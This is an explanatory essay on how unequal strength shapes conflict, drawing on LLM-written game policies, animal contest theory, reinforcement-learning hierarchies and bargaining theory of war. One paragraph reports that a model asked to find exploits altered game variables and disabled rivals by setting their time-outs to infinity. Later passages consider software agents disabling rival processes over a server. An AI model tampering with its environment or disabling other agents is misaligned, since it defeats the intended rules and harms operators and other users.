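### Programs written by language models

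Agents in Gathering no longer have to learn through millions of trials. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the agents' policies as short computer programs and revised each program three times after seeing how it performed. Ten agents shared a map with about 120 places where apples grow. The models based some revisions on the average reward alone and others on the average reward plus measures of equality, peace and how long the apples lasted.

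Models given the fuller report wrote programs that assigned each agent the squares it could reach first, and no agent fired. Models given only the reward also divided the map, but they added combat routines. One program made its agent fire whenever a single shot would remove a rival, chase rivals that had already been hit, and flee when it was one hit from removal. Gemini's programs collected almost the same number of apples under both kinds of report, so the fighting did little to reduce their harvest.

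All ten agents ran the same program, so there was no capability gap. Attacks also offered little gain, because the models were instructed to maximise the average reward, and any apple that one agent gained by shooting another came from a copy of itself. The prompt may have contributed to the combat routines, since it described the game as a dilemma and explained the beam. A useful next step would be to have programs from a stronger and a weaker model compete on one map. The paper leaves different policies for different agents to future work.

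It does describe one way a capability gap could become enormous. When its author asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, the model found that a policy could alter the game's variables, and wrote five attacks. One method was to disable rivals by setting their time-outs to infinity. The attacker would not need to aim, and its rivals could never return to retaliate.

### What a clean test would look like

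None of these experiments varies the capability gap while holding total capability and scarcity fixed and recording all three outcomes. Gathering would suit such a test better than the commons game because its apples grow back on a timer, so agents can't ruin the supply by overpicking or preserve it by shooting each other.

The two sides should differ only in something that helps them fight. Beam range is a better choice than speed, because a faster agent also gets to the apples first. If the two ranges add up to 20 squares, an equal pair would have ten each, a moderately unequal pair 14 and six, and a very unequal pair 18 and two. Going from two squares to six may matter more than going from 14 to 18, so the experimenter should first measure how often each beam wins a forced duel and adjust the ranges accordingly. For comparison, a pair of strong agents would have 18 squares each, and a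 pair of weak agents two each.

Range mainly affects the chance of winning. To vary how much an agent can lose by attacking, the experimenter can't simply change the removal time, because the winner gains from the time the loser is away. The experimenter could instead deduct points from an agent when it is hit, without giving them to anyone. In an equal pair, each agent might lose five points per hit, while in an unequal pair one would lose one point and the other nine. If the penalty applied only when an agent was hit in retaliation for its own shot, the agent would lose these points only as a result of attacking.

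| Outcome | What to record | Error this avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate | First shots, divided by the meetings in which neither agent had yet fired | Counting return fire as attack, or a wider beam's extra hits as extra aggression |
| Mutual fighting | Meetings in which both agents fire | Mistaking one-sided attacks for fights |
| Extraction | Change in each side's share of apples, compared with equal pairs, in meetings without a shot | Treating an unequal but quiet game as peaceful |

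Every pair of agents should begin a meeting the same distance apart. Otherwise the agent with the longer beam would have more chances to fire, and its attack rate would depend on how far it can shoot.

Experimenters also have to decide what happens when two agents hit each other in the same step. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a version of Gathering in which both then left the game. Some agents learned to keep removing each other, so that neither earned anything, until the researchers changed the rule. A rule like this could produce a lot of fighting between equally capable agents that has nothing to do with capability asymmetry.

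Agents also need a way to see how strong their rival is, such as a colour that shows the range of its beam. In a second set of runs, the colour would carry no information. If the stronger agent attacked more only when the colour showed its rival's range, it would be responding to the visible difference in range. If it attacked more in both sets, it might have worked out its rival's range from experience, or its own longer beam might have made firing more rewarding.

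Extraction is the hardest of the three to measure, because a weak agent may stay away from the apples to avoid being shot. After training, the experimenter could stop the agents from learning and make the stronger agent's beam harmless. If the weaker agent still stayed away, the threat alone would be keeping it from the apples. If it came back and ate its share, actual shooting must have been keeping it away.

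None of the experiments above pits teams of different sizes against each other. A further version could vary the number of agents on each side, as in chimpanzee raids. Six agents could form teams of three and three, four and two, or five and one, with the members of each team sharing their apples. Keeping the total at six would hold the competition for apples constant. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test games for learning agents, already includes maps with rooms of apples that players can defend with a beam, and one in which two players have to defend a patch together. Experiments on those maps could also test whether a good defensive position can make up for being outnumbered.

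Each condition would need many separate training runs, because agents trained under identical rules can end up behaving quite differently, as they did across the 20 runs with the simulated fish. A hundred games played by one trained pair show how that pair behaves, but they count as a single observation when estimating the effect of the capability gap.

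## Why a recognised difference in strength can prevent fights

A weaker animal that can tell it would lose a fight has good reason to give way before the fight starts. If it does, a wider gap in strength should lead to fewer fights, even though the stronger side could win them more easily. Biologists developed this argument to explain why animals of the same species usually settle disputes with displays and pushing matches, although many have weapons that could kill.

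### The Hawk-Dove game

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analyses a simple model now called the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals want the same prize, worth V. Each can play hawk, fighting until it wins or is injured, or dove, displaying but retreating if the other attacks. An injury reduces an animal's payoff by D.

| An animal's average payoff | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
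|---|---|---|
| It plays hawk | (V − D)/2 | V |
| It plays dove | 0 | V/2 |

Maynard Smith and Parker looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once almost the whole population uses it. If the value of the prize (V) is greater than the harm from an injury (D), that strategy is always to play hawk. If the harm is greater, a lone hawk among doves wins every prize, but a lone dove among hawks also does well because it avoids fights in which hawks, on average, lose more than they gain. The stable strategy is then to play hawk with probability V/D. If V is 4 and D is 10, animals play hawk 40% of the time, and both do so in 16% of meetings.

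Now suppose at each meeting one animal arrives first, and both know which one. The rule "hawk if first, dove if second" is stable, because a latecomer that fights loses 3 on average and one that retreats loses nothing. Animals that follow the rule get an average of 2 per meeting, compared with 1.2 when they ignore who came first. The opposite rule, which favours the latecomer, is just as stable, and both rules work even if arriving first doesn't make an animal stronger.

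Biologists have struggled to find such arbitrary rules in nature. Male speckled wood butterflies hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In one experiment, a researcher netted the owner of a patch, waited for another male to settle there, and released the original owner. The new owner always won the short contest that followed. But Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, report that in later field observations, returning owners typically won their patches back. They think owners usually win because owners fight better or have more to gain from the place.

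### When the weaker side should yield

Strength can serve as the cue instead. If the stronger animal wins a fight with probability x, a weaker one facing a hawk expects (1 − x)V − xD from fighting and nothing from retreating. It should therefore retreat if

D/V > (1 − x)/x

Between equals, retreating is better than fighting only if the harm from an injury outweighs the value of the prize. If the stronger animal wins 75% of fights, the weaker one is better off retreating once that harm exceeds a third of the prize's value, and at 95%, once it exceeds a nineteenth. The weaker animal should therefore concede more disputes as the gap in strength widens.

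A rule under which the stronger animal yields can also be stable, because a strong animal that broke it would risk injury. But this requires D/V to exceed x/(1 − x), which is 3 when the stronger animal wins 75% of fights and 19 when it wins 95%. Maynard Smith and Parker thought such rules unlikely in nature.

All this assumes that both animals judge their relative strength correctly. Two equally strong animals may each judge the other to be smaller, and then both attack. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a case where the larger animal always wins a fight but a third of all size estimates are wrong. Attacking opponents that look smaller and yielding to those that look larger was still a stable strategy when the harm from an injury was anywhere from about 0.2 to 18 times the value of the prize.

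### Finding out who is stronger

Rivals often learn who is stronger only by testing each other. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams butting heads for a prize worth 10 points, where losing a round subtracts 1 point at first, then 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the stronger ram wins at least 95% of rounds, a ram that loses the first round should quit. If the stronger ram wins 70% to 80%, the loser should hold out until it loses the third round. Between equals, the stable mix is for 28% of rams to quit after losing the first round and 72% to continue until they lose the fourth, even though losing all four subtracts 15 points, more than the prize is worth.

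The biologists Enquist and Leimar developed this idea into the sequential assessment game. Each push or blow gives both animals a rough sample of the difference in their strength, and their estimates improve with each sample. An animal gives up once it is sure enough that it is the weaker one. Smaller differences take more exchanges to detect. By the ordinary rules of sampling, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of exchanges needed for the same confidence. The longest and most harmful fights should therefore be between closely matched animals.

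Fights between males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala* broadly fit the model. They begin with undemanding displays, and only closely matched rivals go on to more demanding behaviour that reveals more about their strength. Across species, the evidence that rivals compare their strength is weaker. Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019), in *All by myself?*, combined studies of many species and found that contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect. If losers were comparing themselves with their opponents, they should have given up sooner against stronger ones. Many seem to fight until they reach their own limit, which biologists call self-assessment.

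*The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, a study of domestic pigs, points out that self-assessment can also make fights between close matches last longer. If animals range in strength from 1 to 10, the weaker animal in a pair that differs by 8 has a strength of 1 or 2 and tires quickly, while the weaker animal in a pair that differs by 1 can have a strength of up to 9 and so fight for longer. Fight length alone therefore doesn't show that animals recognise a difference in strength.

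The distinction matters because an animal that judges only its own strength may fight a much stronger rival until it is exhausted. A gap in strength would then shorten the fight without preventing it. But Pinto and colleagues also found that contests escalated less as the gap widened, although this result varied more between studies than their other results did. Mutual fighting seems to decline with asymmetry, whether or not the animals compare themselves with their rivals.

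### When the weaker side fights anyway

Retreating is worthwhile only if the animal has future prospects to protect. Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, extended their game so that a contest could end in death as well as surrender. How dangerous the fights became depended partly on the value of the prize relative to the contestant's future.

Newly emerged honeybee queens are an extreme case because at most one can inherit the colony. A queen that yields gives up all future reproduction, so rivals fight to the death even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps also fight dangerously inside the fig where they emerge. Leimar and McNamara report that injuries are more severe in species where fewer females emerge in each fig.

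Male *Steinernema longicaudum*, parasitic worms that breed inside dead insects, kill each other. Zenner, O'Callaghan and Griffin (2014), in *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway*, put pairs of males in drops of insect blood for 24 hours. At least one male died in 58% of pairs that had developed through the stage that infects new insects, compared with 13% of pairs that had skipped that stage.

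Neither kind of male could leave, so confinement can't explain the difference. The researchers think males of the first kind normally arrive in a new host with few competitors, so killing one can win them much of the available mating. The others normally grow up among many rivals, including brothers, and so gain less from killing any one of them.

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) used similar reasoning to criticise Maynard Smith and Parker. If only territory owners can breed and vacant territories are rare, an animal that always respects ownership will probably never breed. It loses almost nothing by fighting, so D is close to zero and the condition for yielding fails even when its chance of winning is small. Grafen called this the "desperado effect".

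The effect applies to any difference that makes some animals permanent losers, including adult size. It doesn't apply to a rule that older animals win, because a young animal that yields can expect to win when it is older. A large, permanent gap in strength can therefore lead the weaker side to attack, which the imbalance-of-power hypothesis doesn't predict.

Something similar may explain a surprising result in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (Massote, Palaoro and colleagues, 2025), which compared 36 species. The species with the most dangerous contests consistently showed self-assessment, although the researchers had expected them to assess their opponents most carefully because mistakes would do them more harm. Massote and colleagues suggest that losing or fleeing may be so bad for these animals that they have to fight whoever the opponent is,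 but they had no direct measure of how bad fleeing is.

### Ranks among identical learning agents

Artificial agents can learn who should yield even when none of them is stronger. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues trained groups of six identical agents on Chicken, a game with the same structure as Hawk-Dove. In each episode the agents met in random pairs, and each saw only its opponent's identifying number. An agent playing hawk against a dove received 5, and the dove received −2. Two doves received 0 each, and two hawks received −10 each.

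The agents developed ranks. In each pair, one learned to play hawk most of the time and the other to play dove. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, and 17 of these contained cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

There are 720 ways to rank six agents. If 300 groups each picked one at random, they would produce about 246 different rankings on average, very close to the actual number. Which agent came out on top therefore seems to have been luck. But the pairs didn't settle their relationships independently. If each pair had tossed a coin, nearly 98% of the possible hierarchies would contain cycles. Each agent uses one neural network against all its opponents, so learning to yield to one probably makes it more likely to yield to others.

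Rachum and colleagues then replaced some of the identifying numbers with random ones. The hierarchy weakened as agents identified their opponents less accurately. This is good evidence that recognition causes the hierarchy, because the payoffs and the learning method stayed the same.

Under these payoffs, if agents have no cue and all play hawk with probability p, a hawk expects −10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 15p, and a dove expects −2p. The two are equal when p = 5/13, or about 38%. If the agents instead have a settled rank, the higher one always plays hawk and the lower one always plays dove.

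| | No cue | Settled rank |
|---|---|---|
| Both play hawk | 15% of meetings | Never |
| One plays hawk, the other dove | 47% | Always |
| Both play dove | 38% | Never |
| Share of all choices that are hawk | 38% | 50% |
| Average payoff per agent | −0.77 | 1.5 |

The rank eliminates mutual fighting but raises the rate of hawk play from 38% to 50%. That increase counts as more attacks if playing hawk is itself an attack, but as more extraction if a hawk that meets no resistance has only made a threat. These figures are calculated from the payoffs, and the trained agents still made occasional exceptions.

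Ranks prevent fights, but they don't benefit every agent. The lowest-ranked agent gets −2 in every meeting, less than the −0.77 it would average without ranks. It still can't gain by changing its strategy alone, because playing hawk against a higher-ranked agent would bring it −10. The second-lowest agent outranks one opponent and averages −0.6, slightly better than without ranks.

Punishment of this kind can also pass a hierarchy on to new agents. When Rachum and colleagues put two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones, the untrained agents mostly formed the same relationships among themselves as agents in those positions had in the old group. The median match was 80%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In preliminary runs with faster learning, however, agents settled into one rank for a while and then switched to another.

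In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) found a similar convention about right of way. Two agents had to cross a grid to opposite sides, with a large penalty for colliding and a small one for each step. They started from symmetrical positions, but one learned to go straight while the other stepped aside or waited. The agent that happened to find its goal first became the one that went straight.

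Neither agent needed to recognise the other, because each met only one partner. If two agents that had both learned to go straight met, they would presumably collide until one relearned. A convention formed in one pair or group may therefore fail when agents meet strangers.

A shared signal can avoid both this problem and the permanent losers. Suppose both agents see the same coin toss before each meeting, and heads means that the first yields while tails means that the second does. Neither gains by ignoring the toss, and game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. With Rachum and colleagues' payoffs, each agent would average 1.5, and none would be stuck at −2. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) takes a theory of how social norms could come to supply these signals and applies it to Chicken.

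### Cooperation between unequal partners

Avoiding fights is not the same as cooperating, and unequal power can help with one while damaging the other. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, modelled pairs in which each partner can pay a cost c to help the other. The help is worth (1 + α)b when it comes from the more powerful partner and (1 − α)b when it comes from the weaker one, so a larger α means a wider gap. If w is the chance that the two will meet again, reciprocal help is stable only when

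w > c/((1 − α)b)

With b = 1 and c = 0.4, equal partners need a 40% chance of meeting again to sustain cooperation. At α = 0.5 they need an 80% chance, because the powerful partner receives help worth 0.5 and gives up 0.4 to return it. It gains only 0.1 per round by cooperating, but could gain 0.5 once by accepting help and not returning it. At α = 0.6 it gains nothing from exchanging help, so cooperation fails however often they meet.

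Colnaghi and colleagues also studied the Snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. Either partner can do a shared job alone, such as clearing a blocked road, and the worst outcome is that neither does. When the chance of meeting again was low to intermediate, the most successful strategy cooperated with equals and stronger partners but not with weaker ones, so the weaker partner did the work and the stronger one took advantage of it.

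Whether inequality helps therefore depends on what happens when neither side gives in. In Hawk-Dove and Snowdrift, both sides get their worst result if neither yields, so a visible difference can help by settling which one does. In the helping game, the weaker partner gains nothing by continuing to help a partner that never helps back, so neither ends up helping.

This result may not apply to the power to do harm, because power in this model is the ability to give larger benefits, and the two can have different effects. Colnaghi and colleagues mention a version of the helping game in which unequal ability to punish increased cooperation.

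### Why yielding doesn't protect the victim of a raid

Among chimpanzees, low-ranking males yield to high-ranking ones in their own community, but patrols kill isolated chimpanzees from neighbouring communities. These findings seem contradictory, since a gap in strength prevents fights within a community but leads to killings between communities.

The Hawk-Dove game resolves much of this because it assumes that a dove can always leave unharmed and that the hawk wants nothing more once the dove leaves. Neither assumption holds in most raids. Several attackers surround the victim before it can get away, and if they gain from having fewer rivals, the victim can't satisfy them by giving up the fruit it was eating.

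Suppose a stronger party has already taken the food, and killing the retreating rival would save it 5 units of loss from future competition. If pursuing the rival uses up 1 unit, the stronger party gains on average only when its chance of catching the rival is above 20%. A rival in open forest with its group nearby might escape nine times in ten, so the stronger party does better to let it go. But the stronger party gains by killing a lone animal it has already surrounded, because that animal has almost no chance of escape.

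The same gap in strength can therefore prevent a fight when the weaker side can withdraw, but encourage an attack when it can't. A dominant male also has more reason to accept surrender from his subordinate than from a stranger, because he may later need the subordinate as an ally on patrol.

Some of the reinforcement-learning games resemble raids in this respect. In Gathering, an agent still gains by removing a rival that has stopped firing but keeps picking apples. In the commons game with one armed agent, by contrast, the others could keep out of its territory, which left it less reason to pursue them.

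### Exit, signals and surrender for software agents

For a software agent, retreating means giving up a contested resource without losing everything it was working towards. Suppose an agent needs a server to finish a task worth 100 points and has a 5% chance of winning a fight for it against a far stronger rival. If an unfinished task earns nothing and fighting carries no penalty, the agent expects 5 points from fighting and none from yielding, so, like Grafen's desperado, it should fight. If it could save its work, move to another machine and still earn 10 points, it should yield.

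An operator can therefore make weaker agents less likely to fight, without changing any agent's strength, by giving credit for partly finished work or providing a queue for the server. A queue also gives every agent a turn. A rule that always favours the most capable model would make the same agents lose every time, and an agent that can never finish its task has little reason to follow the rule.

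Agents also need reliable information about a rival's strength in order to yield to it. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that when animals settle contests by apparent size, features that only make an animal look bigger will spread unless rivals can detect the bluff. A language-model agent can easily claim to be powerful, so its rivals should put little trust in such claims. A server's record of which agent may stop which processes is harder to fake. Stable identities also help, because agents that keep changing their names can't form the kind of ranks that Rachum and colleagues observed.

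Surrender prevents a fight only if the stronger agent can see it and has a reason to accept it. A weaker agent that pauses its work but keeps its access could attack as soon as its rival is busy, so the rival may prefer to disable it anyway. The weaker agent could remove that threat by handing its access to an operator, but a rival that gains from its absence would still have a reason to disable it.

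Speed is another difficulty. Animals often display for minutes before they fight, which gives the weaker one time to back down. A command that disables a rival at once leaves the rival no time to do this, so a weaker agent has to concede before any attack, as B would in the dispute over computing time.

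## How bargaining turns unequal strength into unequal shares

In the dispute over computing time, B's best response to A's new command was to give A 94 of the 100 hours before any attack. Bargaining theory explains why both sides should prefer such a deal to a fight and roughly how much the stronger side can get.

### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting costs both sides something. However a war ends, both would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand and save those costs, so he asks what stops them from agreeing.

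Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b. By fighting, A can expect p − a and B can expect 1 − p − b. A deal that gives A a share x leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers the deal if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means that x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to fighting whenever

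p − a < x < p + b

These deals make up the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so it exists as long as fighting costs at least one side something.

Now suppose the prize is 100 hours, A wins 90% of fights, and a fight uses up 2 of A's hours and 10 of B's. A can expect 90 − 2 = 88 hours from fighting, so it should refuse anything less. B can expect 10 − 10 = 0, so it gains by accepting any share. The range for A's share therefore runs from 88 to 100. If a fight uses up none of A's hours, A can expect 90, and the range narrows to 90 to 100. The range stays open because a fight still uses up 10 of B's hours.

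| A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | Range for A's share of 100 | Most A can gain by dealing instead of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 30 to 70 | 40 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 88 to 100 | 12 |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 90 to 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 0 | 10 | 99 to 100 | 1 |

The top row is Fearon's example, in dollars, and also describes A and B before A found its command. From there to the bottom row, the range moves up by dozens of points as A gets stronger. A deal is always possible, but A gains less and less from it. In the bottom row, A gains at most one hour by bargaining, unless B can offer something besides the disputed hours. If negotiating takes A two hours, A does better to attack.

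A's exact share within the range depends on how the two sides bargain. In the 88-to-100 case, if B can make a single final offer, it should offer just over 88. If A can make the final offer, it should demand almost 100. If they divide the benefit of avoiding a fight equally, A gets 94. If each side started with 50 hours, A extracts more than 38 of B's hours in all three deals without a fight.

### Strength compared with current shares

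A strong side has a reason to threaten its neighbour only if it could win more than it already has. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) uses this idea in a model where two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory. Each can accept the other's proposal, reject it and make another, or attack. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its current share.

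If p = 0.9 and fighting would lose A 2 hours and B 10, A can expect 88 hours from fighting. If A now has 50, it is dissatisfied and its threat is credible, so B should raise A's share to 88, just enough to make attacking pointless. But if A already has 90 hours and B has 10, attacking would leave A with two hours fewer on average. B can then safely refuse any further demand, even though the gap in strength is the same.

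When each state knows the other's costs, Powell's model never ends in war. He then assumed that each knows only its own cost, and that the other's could be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory. The satisfied state now has to guess how much to concede and sometimes offers too little. If q is A's current share, the probability of war is

|p − q| − |p − q|²

until the mismatch between strength and shares reaches one half. After that it stays at 25%.

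| | A has 50 of 100 | A has 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins 50% of fights | No credible demand; 0% risk of war | B can demand more; 24% |
| A wins 90% of fights | A can demand more; 24% | No credible demand; 0% |

The 24% depends on Powell's assumption about costs, but the zeros hold for any beliefs about costs as long as neither side likes to gamble.

In this model, equal strength is dangerous when one side has most of the territory. The likely attacker is the side with less, which is no stronger than its target. A large gap in strength is harmless when the stronger side already has a matching share of the territory. A sudden change in strength should therefore matter more than a gap that has existed for years. A's command created a mismatch overnight, but once B had conceded, A had no further reason to attack. The large chimpanzee communities at Taï, which already had larger territories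 than their neighbours, may be in a similar position.

### What makes the difference between a deal and an attack

If A and B can't make a deal, A should attack when p × V > C. With 50 hours each, p = 0.9 and C = 2, A would gain an average of 38 hours by attacking. The calculation is the same in the bargaining model, but there B has to concede at least 38 hours.

Fearon criticises explanations of war that stop at showing that a state's expected benefits from war exceed its costs. Such a state prefers war to its present situation, but both it and its rival may still prefer some deal to war. Whether they reach one depends mainly on whether four assumptions hold.

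The two sides can bargain only if they can communicate. The agents in Gathering have no way to propose a division of the apples, and a chimpanzee patrol can't offer terms to a lone stranger. Such attackers can only attack or leave, so the no-deal condition fits them better.

The prize must also be divisible. Fearon thinks few disputes fail this condition, because the sides can usually pay each other, add other issues to the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have avoided wars with each other by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have alternated as king, but this would have broken too many conventions to work. Agents can divide computing hours as finely as they like, and they could take turns having sole control of a server, which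 can't be divided.

To agree on a division, both sides must have a similar idea of who would win a fight. If each is certain of winning $100 at a cost of $20, each will insist on at least $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Smaller disagreements are more likely to prevent a deal when fighting costs less. Suppose A thinks it would win 90% of the time and B thinks A would win 85% of the time. If fighting would cost A $2 and B $10, A wants at least $88 and B will concede up to $95, so they can still agree. If fighting would cost each of them $1, A wants at least $89 and B will concede only up to $86, so they cannot agree.

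Finally, the deal has to hold, because B gains little by giving up 38 hours if A attacks for the rest the next day. A has no reason to attack while their relative strength stays the same, but it may have one if the concession makes it stronger or if striking first would give it an advantage.

The theory also treats each side as a single decision-maker that bears all of that side's losses. Human raiders bear only a small part of their community's losses, so a deal that suits both communities won't necessarily stop them. A group of software agents could have the same problem if each agent earns credit for its own task but the whole group loses access when one of them attacks.

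### Bargaining in the laboratory

*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) is the key laboratory test of whether unequal strength causes bargaining to fail. In the main experiment, 288 students in Munich played 30 rounds, with changing partners, for a prize of 549 points, or about 11 euros. If a pair failed to agree, they entered a contest in which each bought units of effort. A player who bought 60% of the units had a 60% chance of winning the whole prize, and neither player got back what they had spent.

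The researchers varied strength by changing how many points each player gave up per unit of effort. In nearly equal pairs, one player gave up 4 points per unit and the other 5. In unequal pairs, one gave up 2 and the other 7. If both players chose their effort to earn as much as possible, the stronger one would win 56% of contests in the nearly equal pairs and 78% in the unequal ones. Both players knew these point values before they bargained.

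Half the participants saw a proposed split and could only accept or refuse it. The split gave each player what they could expect from the contest plus half of what the pair would save by avoiding it. This came to 305 points for the stronger player and 244 for the weaker one in nearly equal pairs, and 427 and 122 in unequal pairs. Each player in the other half named the number of points they wanted without knowing their opponent's demand. If the two demands added up to no more than 549, both players got what they asked for, and otherwise they fought.

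| How the pair bargained | Conflict, nearly equal pairs | Conflict, unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse a proposed split | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Name a demand | 26.9% | 53.2% |

The theory predicts that players who care only about their own earnings will always accept the proposed split, so it underestimates how often people fight. Unequal strength doubled the rate of conflict when players had to name their own demands, but made no significant difference when a split was proposed to them.

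Refusals roughly measure who starts a conflict. When proposals were adjusted to strength, the stronger player refused 9.1% of the time in nearly equal pairs and 8.6% in unequal pairs, so a larger advantage didn't make the strong more aggressive. The weaker player refused about 30% of the time in both kinds of pair. Herbst and colleagues connect this to Grafen's desperado effect, since fighting gives the weaker player a small chance of earning more than the stronger one, while accepting guarantees earning less. In unequal pairs, the weaker player's refusal rate fell to about 20% in later rounds, so inexperience probably explains some of the refusals.

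In further sessions with new participants, the researchers offered splits that didn't match the players' strength.

| Strength of the pair | Offer to stronger and weaker player | Stronger refuses | Weaker refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | Half each | 35.1% | 8.3% |
| Nearly equal | 305 and 244 | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| Nearly equal | 427 and 122 | 3.2% | 61.8% |
| Unequal | 305 and 244 | 45.4% | 8.1% |
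| Unequal | 427 and 122 | 8.6% | 32.9% |

These results fit Powell's argument well, if we treat the offers as the players' current shares. When the offer stayed at 305 and 244, a larger advantage raised the stronger player's refusals from 9.1% to 45.4%. When the offer rose to 427, refusals fell back to 8.6%. A larger advantage therefore made the stronger player much more likely to start a conflict when the shares stayed the same, but not when they changed to match that advantage.

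In unequal pairs, a stronger player who was offered 305 points also had good reason to refuse, since the contest was worth about 332 points to a player who fought well. The results fit the theory less well in nearly equal pairs. There the contest was worth only about 169 points to the stronger player, who should have accepted half the prize, but more than a third refused. Some people seem to fight for a share they think they deserve, even when it costs them money.

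### Why free demands failed more often

When players of nearly equal strength named their own demands, half the prize was an obvious choice. They asked for it 67% of the time, and 46% of pairs divided the prize evenly. Players in unequal pairs asked for half only 13% of the time, and fewer than 1% of those pairs divided the prize evenly. Their demands also varied much more.

Herbst and colleagues repeated the game with the split from the other procedure displayed as a suggestion, to test whether unequal pairs failed to agree only because they lacked an obvious number to settle on. Conflict in these pairs hardly changed, at 51.2%, so the lack of an obvious number explains only part of their disagreement. The researchers suspect that people also disagree more about what is fair, or about who would win, when strength is unequal.

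When unequal pairs reached a deal, the stronger player got 312 points on average and the weaker one got 178. In nearly equal pairs, both got about 268. Unequal strength thus let the stronger player take a larger share, but much less than the 427 points it would have received from an equal split of the savings from avoiding a fight. Stronger players earned slightly more from fighting, 318 points on average, while weaker ones earned about 3, so almost all the benefit of peace went to the weaker side. These averages leave out the strong players who demanded the most, because their demands usually ended in a fight.

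Unequal players also fought less hard. When demands failed, a nearly equal pair spent effort worth 306 points on the contest, compared with 228 for an unequal pair. This supports the idea from contest theory that evenly matched opponents fight hardest. But unequal pairs fought twice as often, which more than offset their lower effort and raised the average waste per pair from about 82 points to 121.

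Herbst and colleagues summarise other experiments, which had mixed results. In one, two players alternated offers while the prize shrank, and a lottery decided the outcome if they never agreed. Unequal chances in the lottery had no clear effect on how often they agreed early. In another, equally strong players fought 24% of the time when offered an even split and 55% of the time when offered 70–30, though these players had first won a contest together as allies. In a third group of experiments, which involved no fighting, people responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts because they stayed close to an even split.

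All these experiments involved people playing for small sums, and in the Munich study nobody could take revenge on a former partner, but the results are still useful for designing systems in which agents share resources. A proposed split reduced conflict from 53.2% to 35.9% when strength was unequal, but raised it from 26.9% to 33.6% when strength was nearly equal. An operator might therefore do better to propose a division between unequal agents and let nearly equal agents settle their own. But the proposal has to favour the stronger agent to reduce conflict, so the operator would be enforcing that agent's extraction from the weaker one.

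### Wars between states

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether equal or unequal strength keeps the peace between states. The preponderance-of-power school holds that a large gap is safer because, as A. F. K. Organski put it, the much stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants". The balance-of-power school holds that equal strength is safer because it restrains everyone's demands.

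Powell points out that each school describes half of the bargaining. As a state gets weaker, it becomes more likely to accept any given demand, which makes war less likely, but its rival also demands more, which makes war more likely. We therefore can't predict from the gap in strength alone whether the risk of war will rise or fall.

The evidence he reviewed was contradictory:

- Siverson and Tennefoss found that war was less likely between equally strong states.
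- Kim and Moul, in separate studies, found that it was less likely when one side was much stronger.
- Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality went with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth.
- Mansfield found the lowest risk at both extremes, when power was even and when one side was far ahead.
- Maoz, and later Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman, found no significant relationship.

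Powell thinks this may be because the studies generally didn't account for how much each state already had. Suppose strong states mostly had large shares in one period, while in another several states had recently become strong but still had small shares. A researcher who looked only at strength would find that a large gap was safe in the first period and dangerous in the second, even if the same rule held in both.

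The obvious remedy is to compare power with benefits, as William Reed and colleagues did with interstate data in 2008. Both are hard to measure. Nobody can directly observe how much a government values its present position, and a territory's size may be a poor measure of its value.

Power is also hard to measure. Researchers usually measure it with the capability ratio, which compares two states' material resources, such as military spending, troops, population and industrial output. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how military disputes end. The ratio describes whole countries, but the outcome of a dispute depends on what each side can bring to it and is willing to risk. Total numbers were a poor guide at Ngogo for the same reason.

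Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a better measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same data. According to *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, a short summary of their work, conflict was most likely when the state with fewer benefits had far more power. The finding contradicted earlier assumptions, but this is the mismatch that is dangerous in Powell's model.

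The finding is better evidence than the older studies, which used a measure that barely predicts who wins and so can't reliably show how the chance of winning affects the decision to fight. But the score is fitted to disputes that happened. States that expected to lose may have given in before a dispute began, so the score may be less accurate for them.

War statistics are also a poor measure of extraction. If a weak state gives up territory or changes its policy because it fears an attack, the records may show only another year of peace.

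### Several rivals at once

Bargaining models usually have two sides, but an agent on a busy server may have several rivals and limited time for each. *How strength asymmetries shape multi-sided conflicts* (Cortes-Corrales and Gorny, 2024) models agents that divide their effort among separate contests with different rivals. The agents can't make deals, so the model shows how unequal strength affects conflict when bargaining has failed or was never possible.

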